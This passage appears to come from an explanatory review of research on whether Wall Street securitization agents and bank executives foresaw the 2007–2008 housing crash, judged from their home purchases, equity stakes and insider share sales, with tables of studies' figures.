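However, this test is too imprecise to rule out some restraint. It covers only the 73 agents and 45 analysts who bought during the boom and had usable data. The results are consistent with the agents having cut back, relative to the analysts, by as much as 0.7 times their annual income.

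### Other reasons an aware agent might have bought

Bonuses gave the agents a reason to buy better houses, and could explain part of why they bought more often than the analysts, whose incomes also rose, though perhaps more slowly. But bonuses do not explain why an agent who expected a crash would not wait, since she could have saved the money and bought the same house for less a few years later.

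Some people might knowingly overpay for an impressive house because they enjoy the status of living in it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this would make sense only if the buyers kept the house for a long time, and the securitization agents resold more of their homes than the analysts or lawyers did. According to the appendix, 134 agents bought homes in 2004–2006, and they sold 30 of those homes from 2007 to 2009. That is 0.22 sales per buyer, compared with 0.10 for the analysts and 0.08 for the lawyers.

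The second homes that agents bought in 2004–2005 were also more likely than the analysts' to be condominiums, but they were no farther from the buyers' other homes. The researchers suspect that agents bought some of them to rent out. The difference is only about seven condominiums, so it adds little evidence. Agents also still owned 74 percent of their 2004–2006 purchases at the end of 2010, so many of them may well have bought to enjoy living there.

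An agent could have bought a house and hedged by betting against the housing market, for example by shorting homebuilders' shares. Cheng and colleagues could not see people's other investments, so they cannot rule this out, but they point out that such bets were difficult and risky. Homebuilders' shares do not closely follow the price of any particular house, and a short seller can run out of money if prices keep rising before they fall.

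Hedging is a more plausible explanation for keeping a family home than for buying another one. The agents' jobs already depended on the housing market, so even those with no strong view about prices had a reason to own less property than analysts did. Agents who were worried could have reduced their risk more simply by not buying.

In some American states, a lender whose borrower defaults can take the house but usually cannot pursue the borrower's other assets. A securitization agent who was aware of the housing bubble could have borrowed as much as possible against a house in one of those states, kept the gain if prices rose, and defaulted if they fell, leaving the lender with the loss. A heavily indebted bank makes the same kind of bet with its creditors' money.

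The agents' mortgages do not fit this strategy. Their typical loan was about 80 percent of the home's price in every year, much as in the other two groups. Agents were not significantly more likely than analysts to buy in states that protect borrowers, and they did not take significantly more cash out of their homes by refinancing.

Agents who borrowed 80 percent of a home's price still had a lot to lose. The average home that agents bought in 2005 cost about $832,000 in 2006 dollars, so the deposit would be about $166,000, or about half the average income that agents reported during the boom. A 20 percent fall in prices would wipe out that deposit.

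**Job losses.** The extra sales in 2007 and 2008 might show that some agents saw the worst of the crash coming, or they might reflect job losses. Cheng and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to find out who had left a job. In those two years, about 20 percent of agents and 25 percent of analysts left a job each year.

Among people who left a job, the agents sold homes at a rate of 0.187 a year and the analysts at 0.071. Among people who did not, the rates were 0.073 and 0.061, and the difference was not significant. If agents had been selling because they foresaw further falls in house prices, those who kept their jobs should also have sold more than the analysts. It seems more likely that some agents had bought homes they could not afford without their salaries. But a LinkedIn profile does not show whether someone lost a job or chose to leave it, and the number of sales was small.

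### What the homes cannot show

The agents were not subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. In their 2013 working paper, Cheng and colleagues therefore concluded only that the average agent did not expect any careless lending resulting from securitization to cause problems in the wider housing market.

The average is also consistent with a minority of agents having expected the crash. If a fifth of them expected it and bought nothing in 2005, the others would have had to buy at a rate of 0.151 to produce the average of 0.121. That is more than twice the analysts' rate, but it is possible if opinions on Wall Street were sharply divided.

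The conference list may leave out people who saw the crash coming, because a manager who left the business in 2005 would probably not have registered for an industry conference in January 2006. The study therefore describes people who were still working in securitization near the peak, who may have been more optimistic than those who had left.

An agent could also have seen a smaller risk and still bought a home. For example, a buyer who saw a 15 percent chance that prices would fall by 30 percent, and otherwise expected them to rise by 8 percent, would still expect an average gain of 2.3 percent. Yet a 15 percent chance of a nationwide fall that large should have worried any bank holding senior CDO tranches. The purchases are therefore strong evidence against full awareness, but only weak evidence against the milder form of the incentives view.

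If the agents were sincere, their home purchases do not explain why they were wrong. In *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, a column about the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong raise the possibility of contagious wishful thinking. The agents' extra purchases are consistent with that explanation, but also with the effects of experience or selection.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing pay contracts, for example by making staff hold more restricted stock, would be enough to prevent another crisis. Managers who sincerely expected house prices to rise would have been glad to hold such stock.

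### The real-estate lawyers in an earlier draft

The agents' mistake would be harder to attribute to bad luck if some knowledgeable people outside Wall Street avoided buying homes. Cheng and colleagues looked for such a group in a preliminary draft from April 2012. The draft had a smaller sample of 207 agents, 161 analysts and 425 lawyers outside real estate, and also included 81 real estate lawyers.

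The researchers chose real-estate lawyers because they knew the housing market but did not trade in it. The lawyers might therefore have been less prone to groupthink than people whose careers depended on mortgage deals.

The real-estate lawyers did better with their homes, with an average performance index of −0.1 percent from the end of 2003 to the end of 2010, compared with −2.9 percent for the securitization agents and −2.2 percent for the other lawyers. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the crash was not simply unforeseeable bad luck.

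The evidence for that conclusion was weak. After adjusting for age, the gap between real-estate lawyers and agents was 2.6 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. The most striking difference was that real-estate lawyers who did not own a home bought none in 2004 or 2005. But there were only 23 such lawyers each year. If they had bought at the same rate as the other lawyers, they would have bought about five homes over the two years.

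The real-estate lawyers also owned more homes at the end of 2003, an average of 0.95 each compared with 0.70 for the agents. They may have bought less afterward because they already had the homes they wanted. Location may also have mattered, since the lawyers owned a smaller share of their homes in Southern California, where prices swung most.

The draft found almost no difference between the performance of agents and analysts, whereas the published article reports a gap of 2.7 points. The draft measured performance from the end of 2003 instead of the beginning of 2000, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Cheng and colleagues got similar results in the article when they started as late as the end of 2004. The article also used a larger sample and more local price data, and either could have changed the result.

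The published article does not include real-estate lawyers, and it no longer rejects bad luck as an explanation.

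## What bank chief executives did with their own shares

Most bank chief executives kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost a lot of money on them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimate that the average chief executive lost $31.5 million between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, about half of what his shares had been worth. Few of them probably expected a crash, since they did so little to protect themselves. But the losses are weaker evidence that they had overlooked a smaller risk of one, because executives who knowingly took that gamble would also have kept their shares.

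### How much they stood to lose

Fahlenbrach and Stulz valued each chief executive's shares and options at the end of 2006. Across the 95 banks with complete data, the median equity stake was $35.6 million. The mean was $87.5 million, because 21 chief executives had stakes of more than $100 million. The five largest were:

| Bank | Chief executive | Equity stake |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | James Cayne | $1,062 million |
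| Lehman Brothers | Richard Fuld | $911.5 million |
| Merrill Lynch | Stan O'Neal | $349 million |
| Countrywide Financial | Angelo Mozilo | $320.9 million |
| Corus Bankshares | Robert Glickman | $281.1 million |

The typical chief executive's stake was worth about eight times his total pay for 2006, so a 12 percent fall in its value would cost him as much as he had earned that year. On average, about 90 percent of the stake was in shares he owned outright and options he could already exercise.

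### Larger stakes did not go with better results

If bankers took bad risks because they had too little to lose, banks should have done better in the crisis when their chief executives had more at stake. To test this, Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1 percent:

dollar gain = 0.01 × *S* × (*n* + Σ *m*ᵢδᵢ)

*S* is the share price and *n* is the number of shares the chief executive holds. For each grant of options, *m* is the number of options and δ is how much one option gains in value when the share price rises by $1. If the share price rose by 1%, a chief executive with 1 million shares at $40 and 500,000 options with a δ of 0.8 would gain $560,000. The median gain in the study was $468,000.

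They also calculated percentage ownership, the fraction of the bank that these shares and options represent. The two measures can produce very different rankings. Someone who owns 3 percent of a $1 billion bank gains $300,000 when its shares rise by 1 percent, while someone who owns 0.1 percent of a $100 billion bank gains $1 million.

Larger dollar gains went with worse results. A dollar gain one standard deviation larger, which means 4.7 times as large, went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008, after Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for the bank's market value, its 2006 share return and its book-to-market ratio. Return on equity, an accounting measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower for the same difference. Both patterns remained when they left out investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

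Neither the percentage of the bank's shares that a chief executive owned nor the amount his options gained from greater volatility was significantly linked to the bank's share returns. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in a simple comparison, but that link disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for the banks' market value and book-to-market ratio.

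These results count against Blinder's claim that executives gambled because they would be rich either way. They fit much better with Bebchuk and Spamann's argument that a large stake in a heavily indebted bank is itself a reason to gamble. Fahlenbrach and Stulz prefer the more innocent explanation that these chief executives took risks which looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. Returns alone cannot show which explanation is right.

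### Bank size and past success

The dollar gain depends on both the size of the bank and the chief executive's percentage stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore compared banks of similar market value. But among banks of equal value, a chief executive with twice the percentage stake also has twice the dollar gain, so the two measures should give the same answer.

The results of the dollar and percentage versions differ mainly because of how Fahlenbrach and Stulz treated options. In the dollar version, they compared chief executives whose options would gain the same number of dollars from greater volatility, so the gain was a smaller percentage of a larger stake. In the percentage version, they compared chief executives whose options would gain the same percentage of their whole stake. Both versions explain the same 20 percent of the variation in returns, and the coefficients of one can be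 calculated almost exactly from those of the other.

In the percentage version, a stake 4.7 times as large goes with returns only about 5.5 points lower, which could easily be chance. Even the 9.6-point gap would arise by chance more than one time in twenty. The study is therefore stronger evidence that large stakes failed to protect banks than that they harmed them.

Past success is harder to rule out. A chief executive's stake grows when the share price rises, and a bank's share price may have been high in 2006 because the risks it had taken were still profitable. Stulz (2012) reports in the lecture slides *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* that among 164 large banks in 31 countries, those with better returns in 2006 did worse in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for returns in 2006, but a large shareholding can reflect decades of success.

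### Later studies of pay and bank failure

Bebchuk and Spamann's argument implies that a large stake is most dangerous at a bank with a lot of debt. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú tested this on 129 American financial firms in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis* (2018). They counted 19 as failures, including distressed firms that rivals bought. The four largest stakes in the table above were all in firms among those 19.

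Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú compared chief executives whose dollar gains were at the lower and upper quartiles. The larger gain went with an increase in the estimated chance of failure of 5 percentage points at a firm with fairly low leverage and 9 points at a firm with fairly high leverage. The 9-point increase is substantial because only 15 percent of all the firms failed. When they used other control variables, which also changed the set of firms they could include, the increase at highly leveraged firms ranged from 5 to 23 points. It was largest among companies that owned commercial banks.

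Recent success or bad management does not seem to explain the result. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú controlled for profits and share returns from 2004 to 2006, and their estimates hardly changed. If anything, the firms that failed had been more profitable than the others.

Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú also found that share returns may understate how much risk a bank took. Because of limited liability, a bank whose losses exceed its equity by $1 has the same return, minus 100 percent, as one whose losses exceed it by $20 billion. Shares in fourteen of the firms lost more than 90 percent of their value. Once they corrected for this, the results for share returns came closer to those for failures.

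This supports the incentives view more than Fahlenbrach and Stulz's interpretation does, although the two studies agree on much of the evidence. Both found that larger dollar stakes went with worse outcomes, at least at highly leveraged firms, and neither found that gains from volatility mattered. Chesney, Stromberg and Wagner (2017) also concluded that shareholdings can give executives a strong reason to take risks once leverage is taken into account. In their data, only measures of incentives that included leverage explained how much risk American financial institutions took with their assets before the crisis.

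However, 19 failures are not many, and Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú acknowledge that the stakes may not have caused the failures. Risky banks may attract chief executives who don't mind risk and so are happy to accept a lot of shares.

Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, argue that risk can cause high pay instead of the other way round. They assume that a firm's risk is outside the manager's control and that she dislikes it. To hire her, the firm must then offer

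total pay = pay available elsewhere + compensation for effort + ½γβ²σ²,

where γ is her aversion to risk, β is the fraction of the firm she owns and σ² is the variance of its results. If the last term is $1 million at a calm firm, it is $4 million at a firm whose results are twice as volatile, provided she owns the same fraction of each.

Their data on banks, other lenders and insurers from 1992 to 2008 fit this prediction. They ranked firms by beta, which measures how strongly a firm's shares move with the stock market. After adjusting for size and type of business, the riskiest tenth of firms paid their top executives nearly twice as much in the following year as the safest tenth did. Bear Stearns and Countrywide were consistently among the highest payers for their size, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America paid much less. Even a firm's risk in the year its shares were first listed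 (1987 for the median firm) predicted how much it paid executives years later, and that later pay cannot have caused the earlier risk.

Institutional investors, who have the most influence over pay, held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman take this as a sign that shareholders wanted the risk. *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, a summary from the Tuck School of Business, compares the executives to highly paid servants who do what shareholders want.

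Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, unlike Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, found almost no link between a firm's earlier risk and the fraction of it that its top executives owned. They looked at ordinary movements in share prices, mostly in normal years, and at the five best-paid executives together. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú looked at chief executives and at failures in a crisis, and they let the link vary with leverage. A bank exposed to a rare disaster can look safe until the disaster happens, which may be why Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found a weaker link when they repeated their test with standard estimates of default risk for 2003 to 2006.

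Other evidence suggests that some banks were risky for lasting reasons. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that, among large banks, a return one percentage point lower in the 1998 crisis predicted a return one percentage point lower in the crisis of 2007–2008. The banks that did badly both times relied on fragile funding. The way a bank did business explains this pattern more easily than the stake its chief executive held in 2006.

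Researchers also disagree about which executives' shareholdings mattered. Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch found that chief executives' shareholdings had no direct effect on bank failure, while large shareholdings among other managers significantly increased the risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such link for the four best-paid executives below the chief, but they studied returns and profits instead of failures and had no data on lower-level managers.

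The evidence on particular kinds of pay is also mixed. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú cite Gande and Kalpathy (2015), who found that banks whose chief executives had more to gain from volatility later received more emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, which suggests that options did matter. They also cite Bennett and colleagues (2015), who found less risk at banks that owed their chief executives more in pensions and deferred pay. That finding would support Bebchuk's proposal to tie pay to the bank's debt as well as its shares, but Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú found no significant link in their own sample.

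### What they did as share prices fell

Most of the damage came in 2008, so bank chief executives who in 2007 began to expect a crash still had time to sell their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed 80 bank chief executives through both years, excluding anyone who left the job before September 2007.

In most quarters, these chief executives sold about 2 percent of the shares they had held at the end of 2006. At that rate, they would still have held about five-sixths of those shares two years later. New grants roughly replaced the shares they sold. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no sales. The main exception was the quarter when Lehman Brothers failed. Those who traded that quarter sold almost 10 percent of their holdings on average, too late to avoid most of the losses.

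The next table shows the results. Each column ranks the chief executives separately, so a row does not describe a single person.

| | Value of shares at end of 2006 | Loss by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.3 million | Gain of $13.6 million |
| Lower quartile | $7.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Median | $23.6 million | $5.1 million |
| Upper quartile | $57.3 million | $20.3 million |
| Highest | $894.1 million | $368.4 million |
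| Mean | $61.5 million | $31.5 million |

The mean loss is six times the median because a few chief executives had very large holdings. More than three-quarters of the 80 lost less than the mean, and the largest loss makes up 15 percent of the total.

Together, the chief executives lost 51 percent of the value of their shares. The percentage a typical chief executive lost is less clear. The median loss was 22 percent of the median holding, but the median share price fell by 59 percent, and these medians may come from different people.

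The largest losses were probably greater than the table suggests, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz stopped counting when a chief executive lost his job. The highest loss matches the loss on the largest holding if the share price fell from $152.48 to $89.65. That holding must have been Cayne's, because only he and Fuld had stakes close to that size, and Lehman's shares were almost worthless when it failed. JPMorgan Chase eventually paid $10 a share for Bear Stearns. If Cayne had kept all his shares until then, he would have lost about $835 million, which would raise the group's mean loss to about $37 million.

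The table also leaves out options. Exercising an option loses money when its exercise price is above the share price. This was true of only 12 percent of the options that chief executives held at the end of 2006, but of about 70 percent of the same options two years later.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured chief executives' losses on their shares starting from a time when bank share prices were high. A chief executive who had received his shares cheaply over many years could lose half their value and still have a large gain. After these losses, the average chief executive's holding was worth about $30 million, including the proceeds from any shares he sold.

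### Why an executive who saw the danger might not sell

Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that bank chief executives would have sold their shares if they had seen the crisis coming. But the executives might have kept them for several other reasons.

Ownership guidelines explain very little of why bank chief executives held so many shares. The median chief executive held shares worth more than 25 times his salary, so he could have sold four-fifths of them and still met a requirement of five times salary.

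A sale might also have alarmed investors. Executives have to report their trades, and a bank that borrows overnight can fail if its lenders lose confidence. But this fear would not have stopped someone who was nearly sure that the bank would collapse. If a chief executive thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his shares will become worthless, selling half of them at the current price lowers his expected loss unless the sale raises that chance to 60 percent or more. In general, selling half lowers the expected loss unless it at least doubles the chance of collapse. This calculation leaves out the value of his job and reputation, which might persuade him to keep his shares if he thought the chance of collapse was small.

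The law was a more serious obstacle to selling. Executives cannot legally trade on important information that the public does not have, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that the risk of a lawsuit could have deterred sales. That risk would have been especially high for a chief executive who knew that his bank's loans were much worse than it had disclosed. A chief executive's failure to sell is therefore poor evidence that he did not know about bad loans, but better evidence about his view of house prices, which were public.

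Chief executives could also have protected themselves without selling. In a zero-cost collar, for example, an executive keeps his shares and their voting rights but gives up gains above a certain price in return for protection against losses below another. Executives have had to report such trades since 1996, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none among the chief executives they studied. However, such trades are rare even in normal times, and reporting one could alarm investors as much as a sale would. The search also would not have found bets against other banks or the housing market.

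Loyalty and pride could have kept some chief executives from selling their shares, especially those who had spent their careers building the bank. Selling might have felt like admitting failure. These motives are more plausible in someone with doubts about the future than in someone who expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

The possibility that a chief executive knew he was gambling is the hardest to dismiss. The banker in the earlier example needed his shares to profit from the bet, but he would have refused it if failure had been much more likely. Keeping shares is therefore good evidence that a chief executive did not expect disaster, but he may still have considered it possible. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú's results make a knowing gamble more plausible, because large stakes were most strongly linked to failure at the banks where shareholders had the most to gain from such a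 bet.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz may also have missed some of the money that chief executives took out of their banks, because they did not count shares that an executive bought with his options and sold immediately, and they followed sales only from the start of 2007. A chief executive who had already taken out tens of millions of dollars could more easily afford to leave the rest at risk.

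## What executives had already cashed in, and who sold before the fall

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost fortunes in 2008, but they had already received large sums from bonuses and share sales. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) estimates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion this way, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion.

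Commentators had cited both firms as proof that pay did not cause the crisis. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, received about $461 million from share sales in those years, contrary to New York Times columnist Floyd Norris's claim that most of Fuld's pay was in shares and options that he never cashed in.

These sums weaken the argument that executives must have been sincere because they lost so much. But they do not show that anyone foresaw the crash, because people paid in shares sell some of them in good times and bad. Researchers have therefore compared executives at banks heavily exposed to housing with executives at other banks. Those at the exposed banks sold more, but the studies differ on whether the heavier selling began before or after house prices started to fall.

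### Did the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman end ahead?

Bebchuk and colleagues studied the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executive officers of 2007 at each firm. Nearly all had held senior jobs there since 2000. The researchers left out salaries, which did not depend on results and came to only $9 million for the Bear Stearns team and $17.5 million for the Lehman team over the period.

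Bear Stearns and Lehman both based bonuses on the year's results. Bear Stearns justified its 2006 bonuses by citing record earnings and a 37 percent rise in its share price. It paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007, but Lehman's top executives received bonuses for that year, partly for steering the firm through a difficult mortgage market. Neither firm's pay arrangements required executives to return earlier bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared.

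The table compares what the executives received with what their shares and options were worth at the start of 2000. All figures are in millions of 2009 dollars, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Bear Stearns: James Cayne | Bear Stearns: four others | Lehman: Richard Fuld | Lehman: four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 87.5 | 239.3 | 61.6 | 102.4 |
| Share sales, minus purchases | 289.1 | 817.2 | 461.2 | 389.3 |
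| Value left after the collapse | 11.7 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total received | 388.3 | 1,074.1 | 522.7 | 491.7 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360.3 | 437.9 | 300.8 | 300.4 |
| Gain | 28.0 | 636.1 | 222.0 | 191.3 |

The Bear Stearns team ended about $664 million ahead and the Lehman team about $413 million ahead, while shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. These estimates are probably low because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed pay as zero and valued three Lehman executives' starting holdings at later, generally higher share prices. Only one of the ten executives appears to have lost money, and his starting holdings were valued at almost the peak price of early 2007.

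Cayne gained only about 8 percent on what he had started with, over more than eight years, and without his bonuses he would have lost about $60 million. He sold 2.7 million shares before 2008 and still had 5.7 million when the firm collapsed. Three of his colleagues together sold 5.4 million and kept 1.1 million.

Coming out ahead is also weak evidence that the executives profited from taking risks, because the totals include nine years of pay for running a large firm, and executives at a cautious bank would have received bonuses and shares too. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that both teams would have made much more if their firms had survived. Showing that risk-taking made the executives richer would require knowing what they would have earned by running their firms more safely.

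Even so, the money they had taken out could have made them more willing to gamble. By the end of 2007 Fuld had received about $522 million, or 57 percent of what his equity stake had been worth a year earlier. Cayne had received about $316 million, or 30 percent. In the earlier example of an indebted bank, a banker with logarithmic utility took the bet once his outside wealth reached 6 percent of the value of his shares, and a banker twice as averse to risk took it at 54 percent. Taxes and spending would have reduced these sums, but neither man had all his wealth in his firm.

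### Why Bebchuk and colleagues do not blame pay outright

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives had an incentive to improve short-term results even if this made a large loss more likely later. Both firms made executives wait five years before selling most of their share awards, but these executives had worked there so long that an old award became free to sell every year. Both teams were net sellers in every year from 2000 to 2008, so the current share price always mattered to them. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise early if the share price passed certain targets, and it usually passed them within a year.

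An incentive to take a risk does not prove that anyone acted on it. An executive who saw no danger would have made the same decisions under any pay scheme, and some people care about things other than money. Bebchuk and colleagues also accept that executives who kept so many shares in 2007 did not expect their firms to collapse soon. They therefore conclude only that the influence of pay should be "taken seriously". They add that the case for changing pay holds either way, because a bad incentive could do harm in future even if it did none before 2008.

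Their caution is justified, because they studied only Bear Stearns and Lehman, both of which failed. If executives at surviving banks had cashed out just as much, cashing out could not explain why these two collapsed.

### Fourteen large institutions

Bhagat and Bolton looked at a wider group of 14 institutions. Nine were the first to receive government rescue money in October 2008. The others were Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide, AIG and Mellon Financial, which had merged with one of the nine.

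Between 2000 and 2008, the chief executives of these firms sold shares 2,048 times and bought them on the open market 73 times. They sold $3,467 million of stock, about 100 times the $36 million they bought. Bhagat and Bolton ask whether this is consistent with the "culture of ownership" that many banks advertised.

The ratio is weak evidence of what the executives believed. A chief executive who receives shares as pay rarely needs to buy any, and he has to sell some to raise cash or diversify his savings, as Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge. If the $1,660 million the executives spent exercising options counts as buying, they sold only about twice as much as they bought.

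Bhagat and Bolton then added salaries and bonuses to the net proceeds from shares and subtracted what the executives lost on their shares in 2008. They repeated the calculation with later starting dates. The figures are totals for all 14 firms, in millions of dollars.

| Period | Net share sales | Salary and bonus | Loss in 2008 | Result | Firms whose chief executives ended ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
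| 2000–2008 | 1,771 | 891 | 2,013 | +649 | 10 of 14 |
| 2002–2008 | 1,398 | 667 | 2,013 | +52 | 7 of 14 |
| 2004–2008 | 1,132 | 469 | 2,013 | −412 | 7 of 14 |

Bhagat and Bolton present the longest period as evidence against Fahlenbrach and Stulz, because the executives gained overall while long-term shareholders lost.

This test cannot show whether the executives knew about the risks, because someone who collects nine years of salary and bonuses and sells some shares along the way will often end up ahead even if the crash surprises him. The result also depends on the starting date. If the count starts in 2004, the executives as a group ended up behind, although this was due to Lehman's large loss.

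The result also depends on the method. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that Fuld came out $222 million ahead, while Bhagat and Bolton report a loss of $311 million for Lehman. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth $100 million, which rise to $300 million. He sells a third of them for $100 million, and the rest become worthless. Bebchuk and colleagues would say he broke even, because he ended with the $100 million he started with. Bhagat and Bolton would subtract the $200 million he lost in the crash from the $100 million he received, and report a loss of $100 million.

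Much of the dispute with Fahlenbrach and Stulz comes from their later starting date, because executives could easily have sold many shares during the boom and very few once the crisis began.

### Foresight or ordinary diversification?

Executives could sell very large amounts of stock just to diversify. An executive who sold $10 million of shares every year from 2000 to 2007 would have taken out $80 million before the crash without making any forecast. Some sales were this mechanical. In 2007 Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chief executive, filed more than 30 reports that each showed him exercising exactly 70,000 options and selling the same number of shares.

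Bhagat and Bolton checked whether sales at the 14 institutions were unusual by comparing them with sales at 49 lenders that received rescue money later and 37 that received none. They divided each chief executive's net sales from 2000 to 2008 by the value of his holdings in 2000. The median was 59.7 percent at the 14 institutions, 17.6 percent at the lenders rescued later and 4.0 percent at those that received no rescue money, where shareholders also did best.

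These differences are large, but the 14 institutions were also much bigger than the others. If they gave their chief executives more new shares each year, those executives would have had more to sell relative to what they held in 2000. Chief executives of the largest institutions did cash out more than others, but the comparison doesn't show that they did so because they were worried.

Executives who foresaw the crisis should instead show a change in their trading habits. Bebchuk and colleagues' yearly figures let us look for such a change at the two failed firms. The table gives each executive team's net share sales in millions of 2009 dollars.

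| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | 318 | 162 | 131 | 46 | 48 |
| Lehman Brothers | 93 | 83 | 170 | 167 | 116 |

Bear Stearns executives sold the most stock in 2003 and very little in 2006, just before the share price peaked. Someone expecting a crash would have done the opposite. Executives at Lehman, which failed within six months of Bear Stearns, doubled their sales in 2005. That looks more like foresight, though a rising share price could explain some of the increase.

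Executives at similar banks with fewer mortgages make a fairly good comparison group, because they had much the same ordinary reasons to sell but less reason to fear a housing crash. It also helps to compare people within the same bank, since a chief executive should know more about its risks than an outside director. If private information drove the sales, sales should have risen most among well-informed people at banks exposed to housing.

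### Selling after house prices turned

Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that from mid-2006, when house prices first fell, insiders at banks with high exposure to housing were 20 percent more likely to sell shares than insiders at banks with low exposure. The difference was larger for chief executives. Cziraki found no difference between the two groups of banks before 2006.

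An earlier draft, *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (Cziraki, 2011), has somewhat different estimates and explains the method. It covers legal, reported trades by executives and directors at 100 large lenders. Cziraki sorted the lenders into three groups by their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and placed those that failed or merged in the worst group. He used poor returns during the crisis as a sign that a lender had taken more risk beforehand.

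He then compared the groups' trading in earlier years, allowing for differences in pay, bank size, past share returns and other reasons for selling. The table shows how insiders at the worst-performing banks differed from those at the best-performing banks in 2006.

| Insiders | Difference in 2006 |
|---|---|
| All insiders | The proportion who increased their holdings was about 4 percentage points lower; net sales were $4.8 million to $7.0 million higher per bank |
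| Executives | The proportion who increased their holdings was 8 to 10 points lower |
| Independent directors | No difference in the proportion who increased their holdings until 2007 |
| Chief executives | About 11 points less likely to increase their holdings; they sold about 9 percent more of their shares |

Chief executives at the worst-performing banks normally sold about 4 percent of their shares on the open market each year, so selling an extra 9 percent was a big change. They could not have been reacting to falling share prices, because the worst-performing banks had slightly higher returns than the best-performing ones in both 2005 and 2006.

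Cziraki also looked at individual quarters, this time measuring exposure by how closely a bank's shares moved with BBB-rated mortgage securities during the crisis. In the first three quarters of falling house prices, insiders at the most exposed banks sold an extra $1.6 million, $2.7 million and $1.8 million per bank, compared with their usual $5.8 million. These sales came at least a year before investors marked down the banks' shares.

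These results suggest that executives knew better than investors how much a fall in house prices would hurt their own banks, but not that they had predicted the fall. Cziraki concludes that they considered mortgage securities profitable while house prices were rising and changed their minds when prices began to fall.

The evidence has some weaknesses. In the draft, executives at the worst-performing banks were less likely to add to their holdings in 2006, but the dollar value of their sales that year was not significantly higher. Single large trades can also skew the results. One Citigroup director sold $738 million of shares in 2006, reportedly for "estate tax planning purposes", and Cziraki had to limit the effect of such outliers. Sorting banks by how they later fared also makes it easier to mistake a difference with another cause for foresight.

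### Selling before the peak

In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) looked for signs of foresight in earlier sales, made between January 2005 and March 2006. They reasoned that executives who expected a crash would sell well in advance and then stop, because selling shortly before bad news could lead to prosecution.

They studied 170 banks and focused on five top roles: chairman, chief executive, chief financial officer, chief operating officer and president. They calculated how much more of the bank these executives sold in the 15-month period than in the 12 months before it, as a percentage of the bank's market value. They then estimated

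crisis return = β₀ + β₁ × change in sales + γ × bank characteristics in 2004,

where the crisis return is the bank's annualized share return from July 2007 to December 2008. If executives sold more at banks that later did badly, β₁ should be negative.

The estimate of β₁ was −0.163, which means that extra sales worth 1 percent of a bank's market value went with a return about 16 percentage points lower. A more typical difference between banks, one standard deviation, was about 0.45 percent of market value, or just under $2 million at the median bank, and went with a return 7.3 points lower. The average bank lost 28 percent a year over the same period.

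Among banks with above-median real estate lending in 2004, the same difference in sales went with a return 13.3 points lower. Peydró and colleagues found no significant link between sales and returns at the other banks, or for sales by independent directors or less senior officers. One would expect this pattern if the best-informed people were selling because of what they knew about their banks' mortgages.

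Ordinary diversification explains this less easily than it explains the totals at Bear Stearns and Lehman. Peydró and colleagues found a stronger result when they excluded sales tied to option exercises, which are often routine. The result also held when they controlled for pay, though they could do so for only 44 banks, most of them larger. But executives at fast-growing real estate lenders may have built up wealth in their banks' shares faster than other executives, which would have given them more reason to diversify. Controlling for past returns and pay reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

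Top executives also did not generally rush to sell. The average team sold 0.29 percent of its bank over the 15 months and about 0.25 percent over the previous 12, so its monthly rate fell slightly. The evidence of foresight therefore comes entirely from differences between banks.

Even the executives who sold more in this period could have done so without predicting the national downturn in house prices. According to Cziraki's draft, house prices in Boston had stopped rising by June 2005, and prices in Cleveland and Dallas began to fall in February 2006. An executive who knew that his bank depended on real estate could have seen this and decided to hold fewer shares.

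### The disagreement over dates

The two studies contradict each other on timing. Cziraki found no unusual selling in 2004 or 2005 and a clear increase after May 2006. Peydró and colleagues found that sales before April 2006 predicted losses in the crisis, while sales from July 2006 to June 2007 did not.

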